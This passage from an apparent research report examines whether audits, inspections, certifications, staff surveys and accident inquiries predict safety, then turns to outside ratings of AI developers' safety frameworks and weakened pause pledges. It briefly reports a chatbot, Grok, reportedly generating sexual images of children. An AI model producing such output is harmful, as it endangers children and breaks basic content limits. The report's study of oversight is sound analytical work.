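- Pay should reward accuracy. A bonus for each violation would replace the incentive to overlook faults with one to exaggerate them.
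- Auditors should have training in the particular kind of audit, and some of them should be new to the site. The evidence for both is statistical and the effects are modest.
- Surprise probably helps, but the evidence is weak. In Gujarat it was the re-checks that came without warning, while unannounced factory audits did not find significantly more violations than announced ones.

The first three conditions are uncommon in practice. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

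### Random inspections and later injuries

Government inspectors meet several of these conditions, since employers neither choose nor pay them. But it is hard to measure whether their visits prevent injuries, because inspectors often come after a serious accident, and injury rates usually fall after a bad period anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the effect of inspections.

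California's workplace-safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which largely avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. The injury estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly have been as small as 2%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

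They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that employers must keep. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress under the same title that inspectors often find incomplete logs and order employers to improve them, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

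The study did not fully meet what Levine called the "gold standard" of evidence, random selection, because the researchers had no list of the workplaces that were in the draw but not selected. They had to find similar workplaces for comparison themselves. A review by the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence "moderate" for this reason, but noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

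The same researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by a proper lottery. It covered 13,251 workplaces, mostly with two to four times the average US injury rate. According to Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, over the year of the inspection and the next three, the selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

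Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces during those years, and they visited about a quarter of the unselected ones within three years, so comparing the two groups understates the effect of inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate in the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

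Inspections therefore probably prevent some injuries, but most injuries still happen. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and found that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting those places. Inspecting the places with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

### Do certified workplaces have fewer injuries?

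A company can also have outsiders assess it by seeking certification. OHSAS 18001, a standard since replaced by ISO 45001, required a workplace to adopt certain procedures for managing safety, but not to reach any particular injury rate. A certificate could therefore have been as uninformative as the Leapfrog hospital scores.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries and illnesses. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer cases than comparable ones. The researchers then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their records changed. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. The study included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards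 and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. BSI sells certification, and the word "proven" in its title is too strong for a matched comparison. For example, a company might seek certification just after hiring a better safety manager, who could be the real cause of the improvement.

An earlier study of 211 listed US manufacturers, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), also found better safety performance after certification.

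As with the cyber-insurance answers, the certificate can help a customer choose between two suppliers even if it only attracts safer workplaces and does not make them safer. Whether certification itself improves safety matters a great deal to a government considering making it compulsory. Once every company has a certificate, it no longer identifies the safer ones, and any such improvement is the only remaining benefit.

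Some safety schemes also produce good figures by admitting only workplaces that already have them. The US government's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise workplaces with good safety systems, and members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but Levine pointed out that a below-average rate is a condition of membership. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join, so the members will appear to have improved. A safety label for AI developers that excluded any company with a recent incident would have the same problem.

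### Companies that report their own violations

The evidence on self-assessment so far has mostly been discouraging, but a company that reports its own violations, unlike one that gives itself a high score, is admitting something that could cost it money. The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages such admissions by reducing penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

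Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile moved enforcement away from these companies, and Toffel and Short conclude that the lighter treatment seemed justified.

Lighter enforcement complicates the result, because inspectors who visit less often usually record fewer violations even if nothing has changed. The 2008 version of the study also found a decline in abnormal events, such as accidents, that released toxic pollution, which is harder to explain by fewer inspections.

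In that version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean compliance records but not at those with a history of problems. Some facilities with poor records may have reported their own violations mainly to get inspectors to leave them alone, though the result does not prove it.

Disclosure was therefore informative when regulators could combine it with a company's past record. If they had accepted every disclosure as a sign of good faith, they would also have relaxed their scrutiny of facilities that showed no improvement. They had those records only because they had been enforcing the rules, so a regulator that stopped inspecting companies once they began to report themselves would gradually lose the ability to tell which reports to trust.

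## What accident inquiries found about earlier safety assessments

Disasters are too rare to study the way researchers study injuries, but after a major accident investigators can often obtain a company's internal audits, staff surveys and emails, and work out what its managers knew beforehand. Inquiries into a refinery explosion, an oil-well blowout and two airliner crashes did this in unusual detail. All three found earlier warnings, which varied greatly in how precise they were and who received them.

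### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. In *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes a series of assessments, most of them blunt, that BP had made of its own safety in the preceding years.

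| Date | Assessment | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Refinery managers' review of maintenance | The area where the explosion later happened fell below the minimum standard on 22 of 24 items | Staff still left needed repairs undone during later shutdowns |
| September 2003 | BP safety audit | Infrastructure and equipment in "poor" condition | Extra spending in the 2005 budget, mostly on docks, utilities and storage tanks |
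| March 2004 | BP review of 35 audits across the company | Widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules, and a poor grasp of major hazards | A campaign on work rules, aimed mainly at individual injuries |

In late 2004, after another fatal accident, the refinery's manager, Don Parus, commissioned a staff survey. He wanted to learn what he called the "brutal facts", according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine. Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and delivered their report in January 2005, two months before the explosion.

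The consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents at Texas City." Employees described pressure to keep producing, too few staff, inadequate training and equipment in bad repair. They thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. They ranked "making money" first among management's priorities and "people" last.

The refinery's leaders accepted all this. In February they presented the main findings to two senior BP refining executives and asked them to reverse $41 million of budget cuts the following year. BP had told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by 25%, and Parus had won back less than half of that. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, he summarised the survey for the plant's supervisors and also told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

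That judgement was based on personal injuries, which the nuclear and chemical-plant studies suggested are a poor guide to the risk of disasters. Senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but held back because the injury rate had improved. But leaks and other releases of material had risen by 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded these figures but did not use them to manage the refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the attention to injury rates "helped mask severe shortcomings in process safety", meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions.

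The survey correctly identified several weaknesses that contributed to the explosion, including understaffing, poor training and faulty equipment. But none of the survey findings that the Board lists mentions the unit that exploded. The refinery's computer records contained much more specific evidence. They showed that in the five years before the explosion, the liquid in that same tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups. Operators had not reported this, and managers had not looked at the records.

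On the Board's recommendation, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". The panel also criticised BP for relying on its own staff for audits and concentrating on legal compliance. It said that auditors kept finding the same faults because nobody had dealt with the causes.

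Unlike the hospitals and defence contractors that gave themselves excellent scores, BP's refinery managers were often candid in internal documents, perhaps because they were writing for colleagues and wanted money for repairs. Outsiders would have learned little from their candour at the time, because BP released the survey only after the explosion. AI developers may also have internal assessments that are franker than their readiness claims, and outsiders would have the same difficulty learning of them.

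### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean, killing eleven people. Lloyd's Register, an outside consultancy, had reviewed the rig's safety culture for Transocean and surveyed workers from 12 to 16 March, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2010), which summarised a New York Times report on the leaked results.

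The review covered four rigs and Transocean's Houston headquarters. Energy Voice, also drawing on the Times, says the company commissioned it after "a series of serious accidents and near hits". Across the four rigs, 43% of workers said they feared reprisals for reporting problems, and on the Deepwater Horizon about 54% did. Nearly 40% of the workers interviewed on the four rigs said that officials typically investigated past problems just to find someone to blame.

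In an assessment commissioned by Transocean, workers on the Deepwater Horizon said that they often saw unsafe behaviour and that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. They also admitted to putting false entries into the company's system for recording safety observations, because "nearly everyone" considered the system counter-productive. A separate 112-page assessment of the rig's equipment, also commissioned by Transocean, supported the workers' concerns.

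British inspectors had reached a similar view of Transocean's culture in the North Sea. In 2009 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, examined four of the company's rigs there. It praised the training, the support for staff and how the company told workers about safety incidents, according to SHP, a health and safety magazine. But it warned of a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010) dates this warning to two months before the blowout. Both the praise and the warning can be true, because a company can be good at telling workers about the incidents it knows of while workers who fear punishment don't report others.

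After the disaster, a Transocean spokesperson said that the rig had gone "seven consecutive years without a single lost-time incident" (an injury that keeps someone off work), as quoted in Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*. The company also said that the US Coast Guard had inspected the rig seven months before the blowout and certified that it fully complied with marine safety standards, including those for fire and gas detection (ProgramBusiness).

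The Coast Guard also investigated the disaster and, in *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), blamed Transocean's "poor safety culture". According to *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011), the investigation found that bad maintenance, inadequate training and bypassed alarms and shutdown systems had kept the crew from shutting down the well after it blew. If Transocean's account of the earlier inspection is correct, the Coast Guard had passed the same rig that it later found to be badly run. The staff survey was a better guide to the rig's safety than the certificate or the injury record.

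Even so, it is hard to say that Transocean ignored the survey. The blowout happened only five weeks after the last day of surveying, which left very little time to analyse the answers, let alone overhaul the rig or persuade frightened workers to speak. The survey also suggested only that something might go wrong on the rig, and gave no reason to expect trouble from a particular well.

Transocean had a far more specific warning four months earlier, in December 2009, when oil and gas flowed up a well onto another of its rigs, in the North Sea. A blowout preventer, a large valve on the well, stopped the flow just in time. Transocean did not fully share its findings with workers elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). As with the tower at Texas City, the company had evidence of almost exactly the accident that later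 happened, but that evidence did not reach the people who needed it.

Insurance Journal (2012) reported that Cheryl MacKenzie, who led the Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, saw an "eerie resemblance" to the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. BP and Transocean had both focused on injuries to individual workers and neglected the dangers of the drilling process.

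The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) suggested that the US securities regulator should make drilling companies disclose more about safety, such as the results of safety-culture surveys. This would have let investors see warnings like the one from Transocean's workers, but it could also make the surveys less reliable. The workers had answered in confidence, and a company that has to publish the results has a reason to press its staff for more favorable answers.

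### Boeing and the 737 MAX

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate some of its work to the companies it regulates. Boeing has had this authority since 2009, and more than 1,000 of its employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. They must do this work independently of Boeing, but because Boeing employs them, much of the certification of a new Boeing aircraft is self-assessment with legal force.

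The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its judgements of the FAA are somewhat partisan, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

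Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in under five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Whether or not the certification complied, the certificate was weak evidence that the aircraft was safe. The Coast Guard's approval of the Deepwater Horizon and the hospitals' full marks for having hand-washing protocols were also weak evidence of safety.

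The committee found cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf did not tell the agency things that could have made the MAX safer. In some instances, an employee raised concerns within the company in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately, according to Business Jet Traveler. These concerns were about the aircraft itself, so they were more specific than survey answers about morale or fear. Delegation should have let the FAA hear such doubts early, since these employees were acting as its representatives.

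After the crashes, Boeing rebuilt much of its safety organisation. In 2019 it opened Speak Up, an online channel for confidential reports. In 2020 the FAA accepted the safety management system of Boeing's commercial aircraft division as meeting the intent of national and international standards, but Congress ordered an outside review the same year.

The experts began work in March 2023 and had unusually good access. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour. Their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024. Koenig (2024) opened his account of the report with the "disconnect" the experts saw between senior managers and workers.

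Boeing's written procedures followed the international standards, but many employees could not explain the safety programme or its purpose, and staff doubted that it would last. They did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. But those managers could influence pay and promotion, and might have to investigate reports about their own part of the company. Boeing counted how many people had completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned from it. The experts asked for figures showing whether its reforms had worked for the staff who do the FAA's work, and Boeing provided none.

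Boeing audited these engineers every year, as the rules required. But each engineer's company supervisor, who had a say in their salary and career, took part in the audit. An engineer who had blocked something the company wanted could therefore be assessed by someone with an interest in that decision.

The experts' review was close to an embedded assessment and had some of the same drawbacks. Non-disclosure agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published report, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The experts relied mainly on qualitative methods and examined only one manufacturer, so a reader cannot tell whether Boeing's culture was worse than its competitors'. But the interviews did show that an approved safety system can exist largely in documents rather than in practice, which the experts could hardly have learned by reading the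 documents.

In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). The FAA's response was more definite than managers' responses to most of the warnings at Texas City, but it came more than five years after the first crash.

### Correct warnings without action

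These cases are not unusual among accidents that investigators have examined. Norway's offshore regulator found that companies had often faced "clear and repetitive symptoms" of failing safeguards before a major accident, but had not recognised them as alarming or had handled them badly. One reason was that managers took a fall in incidents as proof that their safeguards worked. Anthropic could make the same mistake when it treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as reassuring.

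Managers who recognise a warning may still have reasons not to act on it. Repairs at Texas City would have cost money immediately, while an explosion might never happen. The Telos consultants reported that some staff thought it was more acceptable for managers to put off spending on equipment, because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". Managers were judged on injuries and budgets during their own time in charge.

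A change to bonuses seems to have made this worse. Until 2003, bonuses at the refinery depended partly on how promptly staff completed safety tasks arising from audits and investigations of dangerous processes. BP then dropped that measure. Staff completed 95% of the tasks on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for process safety linked the decline to the change. Other things were going wrong at the refinery in those years, so the change may not have caused the whole decline.

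A vague warning is also easier to set aside. A manager who hears that staff fear a catastrophe does not know which unit to close, and closing all of them would be enormously expensive. If a record shows that one tower overfills at most start-ups, the remedy is obvious and fairly cheap. At both Texas City and Transocean, senior managers or head office commissioned the surveys that produced the general warnings, while the specific warnings stayed in a database or a regional office. Someone had to look for the particular faults that would explain the workers' fear, and a better survey would not have done that.

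### Selection and hindsight

Inquiries are held only after disasters, so they cannot show how often similar warnings were followed by no disaster. If staff at 90 of 100 refineries feared a catastrophe, and their fear was unrelated to the real danger, about nine in ten inquiries into explosions would still find that workers had been afraid. If staff were afraid at only 20 of the 100, and every explosion happened at one of those 20, their fear would be very informative. Even so, in a year with one explosion, there would be no explosion at 19 of those 20 refineries.

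Surveys from places that escaped disaster would distinguish these situations, and the Transocean review includes a very small comparison of this kind. Fear of reprisals was 54% on the Deepwater Horizon and averaged about 39% on the other three rigs, if each of the four rigs supplied the same number of answers. One would expect a difference in this direction if the survey measured danger, but with four rigs and one disaster, chance alone would put the disaster on the rig with the most fear a quarter of the time.

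Investigators also know that an accident happened, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning of an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. This bias affects which documents they pick out and how ominous those documents seem, though it can't have altered the wording of a survey from January 2005. With 600,000 pages to search, a committee would probably find something that looked like a warning even at a well-run company.

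A business plan for the Texas City refinery, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The refinery's history makes this prediction less impressive. Accidents there had killed 23 workers in the previous 30 years. If those deaths had been independent of one another, the chance of at least one more would have been 54% over 12 months and 68% over 18 months. The true figures are somewhat lower because one accident can kill several people, but the prediction would still have had a fair chance of being right in an ordinary year. It was also a prediction of a death, not of an explosion that killed 15 people.

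The forecast's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the people who made it could see the disaster coming. This does not excuse BP, since a workplace where a death is expected every year or two needs urgent attention whether or not an explosion is imminent. The refinery's health and safety manager came closer to foreseeing the disaster in a February email, writing that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening".

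Good investigators try to correct for hindsight by reconstructing what people knew at each moment. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the Deepwater Horizon's crew did what made sense to them at the time, given their experience and what their companies expected of them (Inspectioneering's *CSB Macondo Investigation Finds Risk Management and Regulatory Oversight Still Inadequate* (2016)). Hindsight is harder to correct for in the Boeing experts' review. The experts were not investigating an accident, but in January 2024, shortly before they finished, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. They wrote that the serious quality problems that became public during their work had "amplified" their concerns, and nobody can know how severe their findings would have been if those problems had not emerged.

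The Baker panel's work partly avoids the selection problem, because it examined BP's four other US refineries as well as the one that had exploded. It found significant weaknesses in the safety culture of all five, so a poor culture did not distinguish Texas City from the refineries that had not had a comparable disaster. The refineries did differ in degree. At Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, BP had failed to create trust between managers and workers, and Toledo was the only one of those three where the panel did not see signs of improvement. Toledo later had a fatal fire, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) discusses alongside the Texas City explosion. That fire is hard to count as a successful prediction, because it happened in 2022, 15 years after the panel's report.

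## Outside ratings of AI developers' safety frameworks

Outsiders who grade AI developers have to rely mostly on what the companies publish, sometimes supplemented by a questionnaire, whereas the panel that examined BP's refineries could interview workers and read internal audits. In the two most detailed ratings, every developer gets low marks, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. Nobody has yet shown that developers with higher grades have fewer incidents.

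### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted categories.

| Category | What it covers | Median score | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
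| Risk identification | Which dangers the company looks for and how they could lead to harm | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts and which test results trigger which safeguards | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | The safeguards and the evidence that they work | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who checks | 20% | 49% | 75% |
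| Overall | | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it copied the best provision written by any of the twelve companies.

For each criterion, the researchers gave each company a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company got 0% if its framework did not mention the subject, and 50% if it described a structured approach with important gaps. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can dispute individual scores.

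One criterion asks whether independent experts review the company's risk models, which are its step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could lead to a disaster. Five companies scored 0%: Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. The highest score was 50%, shared by Anthropic, G42 and xAI. This criterion makes up 20% of the score for risk modelling, which makes up 40% of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total:

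0.20 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.02

The criterion is therefore worth two points out of 100, and Anthropic earned one of them for writing that it expected its security audits to include "independent validation of threat modeling". It did not mention outside review of its risk models for its main areas of concern, so a stricter reader might have given it 10% on this criterion, which would have lowered its total by less than a point.

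Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, so a few such judgements could reverse their order. The gap between those two and the rest is much harder to explain that way. G42, an Emirati company, was third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework and presumably knew what would score well on its own criteria. Cohere came last with 8%.

The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so a low score does not mean a company is unusually careless. The peer ceiling suggests that better frameworks are possible, although companies outside the leading five wrote the best provisions on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may face less pressure to keep their commitments. A company with weaker models can promise elaborate precautions that it may never need.

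None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model may succeed. A reader could not tell from OpenAI's 2025 framework whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate was good enough.

The scores measure only what companies have written. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports them. A company can also set a promised threshold too high to catch anything, or hire an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect either problem, and that it may underrate a company that does more than it documents.

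### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded nine companies in six domains. Each expert covered the domains closest to their field. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the domains, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

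The table compares the results with scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier, and from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Grade, 2026 | Score, 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey | Framework score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | Yes | 20% |
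| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | Yes | 21% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | Yes | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not rated | No | No framework |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | No | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | No | No framework |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | No | No framework |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its summer score is only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

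The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. In the previous edition, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the worst possible grades in this domain (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*). The highest grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing.

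According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. To fill some gaps, the institute sent each company 35 questions, 16 about whistleblowing and the rest about topics such as outside testing and internal use of models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind described their policies in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline, which gave reviewers something to assess.

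The five companies that answered the survey received the five highest scores. Companies that care more about safety may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. This was the first time xAI did not respond, and its score fell to about half of what it was a year earlier. The reviewers had more serious reasons for marking it down, including reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children.

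A company that discloses a weakness can also look worse than one that keeps quiet, as with Leapfrog's hospital grades. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing of a model related to its own internal use of it, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers criticised it for this. Other companies may have done the same, or allowed no outside testing before internal use, without disclosing it.

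The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It did not rate how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely publish enough information to judge this.

### How far the raters agree

Five companies have both an index score and a framework score, and the correlation between the two is 0.87. This is high, but with only five companies it just misses statistical significance. The ratings are also not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own safety-frameworks domain.

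The raters disagree on some companies. Meta scored 21% for its framework and Google DeepMind 20%, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while the other raters also count safety research and documents about particular models.

xAI shows the difference between promises and conduct even more clearly. It scored 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers. The index reviewers gave it an F for governance and accountability.

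Readers cannot tell how much the seven index reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It also let each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave a B and others a D.

### Promises kept and promises weakened

Some researchers have asked the narrower question of whether companies did what they had promised. In 2023 and 2024, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

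OpenAI met 25 of the 30 requirements, Apple met four, and the average was 16. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average score of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero. But a zero could mean that a company had weak protection or that it had not published the details, which it had never promised to do. Publishing everything could also help thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the requirements on model weights with public evidence, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

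Some high scores were equally uninformative. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The four questions on this commitment are worth 13 of the 100 available points, and Apple's total score was 13.

Even yes-or-no questions required judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, then discussed the rest with their colleagues. Random answers with the same overall share of yeses would have matched about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children". They also could not tell whether the commitments had changed the companies' behaviour.

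A promise to publish a document is much easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By November 2025, eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Mistral, which came last in the index, was also among the eight.

Companies that did publish frameworks have since changed them. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each from Google DeepMind and xAI:

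| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for models that speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A threshold with no figure |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case for a model "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
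| xAI | Outside experts will test safeguards | xAI may show outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |

xAI's earlier version was a draft. It also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests when xAI released it in July 2025. The final framework, published the following month, left those thresholds out. xAI may have concluded that it had set them badly, but it published no explanation that would let an outsider judge.

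The index reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or abandoned their most important pledge, which was to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

However, all four companies had higher overall scores than a year earlier. Because the index averages many measures, a company can raise its overall score while withdrawing the promise that an outsider might care about most. A published score can also become outdated when a company drops a promise. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained its pause commitment. The criterion covering that commitment is worth 3.25 points out of 100, and Anthropic earned half of them. If the current policy earned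 none and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would fall by 1.6 points, about enough to eliminate its lead over OpenAI.

Developers have a serious argument for flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its policy. Stelling and colleagues also cite the view that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, since an unwelcome finding would force it to stop. Supporters told Transformer, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that voluntary commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how a rule might work.

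But if every company measures its safeguards against its competitors', one company that weakens its safeguards gives the others a reason to weaken theirs. Flexible wording also makes a framework less useful for prediction. An outsider who reads that a company "may" pause learns little about what it will do, and can never show that it broke a commitment.

### What staff think

Neither rating uses a safety-climate survey. Stelling and colleagues judged culture from the wording of the frameworks. The closest thing to a staff survey they describe is xAI's statement that it might ask employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI". Such a survey would not ask staff whether managers ignore their warnings. On the single criterion that covers such practices, NVIDIA scored 75% and xAI scored 50%. NVIDIA scored higher partly because it interviews engineering teams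 about early signs of risk, but it keeps the answers inside the company.

The Future of Life Institute sent its questionnaire to companies, so it received official answers about whistleblowing rather than employees' views. The reviewers used leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents to judge whether staff felt safe reporting problems. The institute acknowledges that this approach may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

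The reviewers found that written policies were a poor guide to how companies treated their staff. They thought the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with the companies' policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but Meta had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. People had also complained of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

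Outsiders also learn from employees who leave. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week, warning of risks. They may know about specific problems that a survey would miss. But they are a self-selected group, and a few resignations don't show whether 5% or 60% of their former colleagues agree with them. The Texas City survey was more informative on this point because it also covered employees who did not intend to leave.

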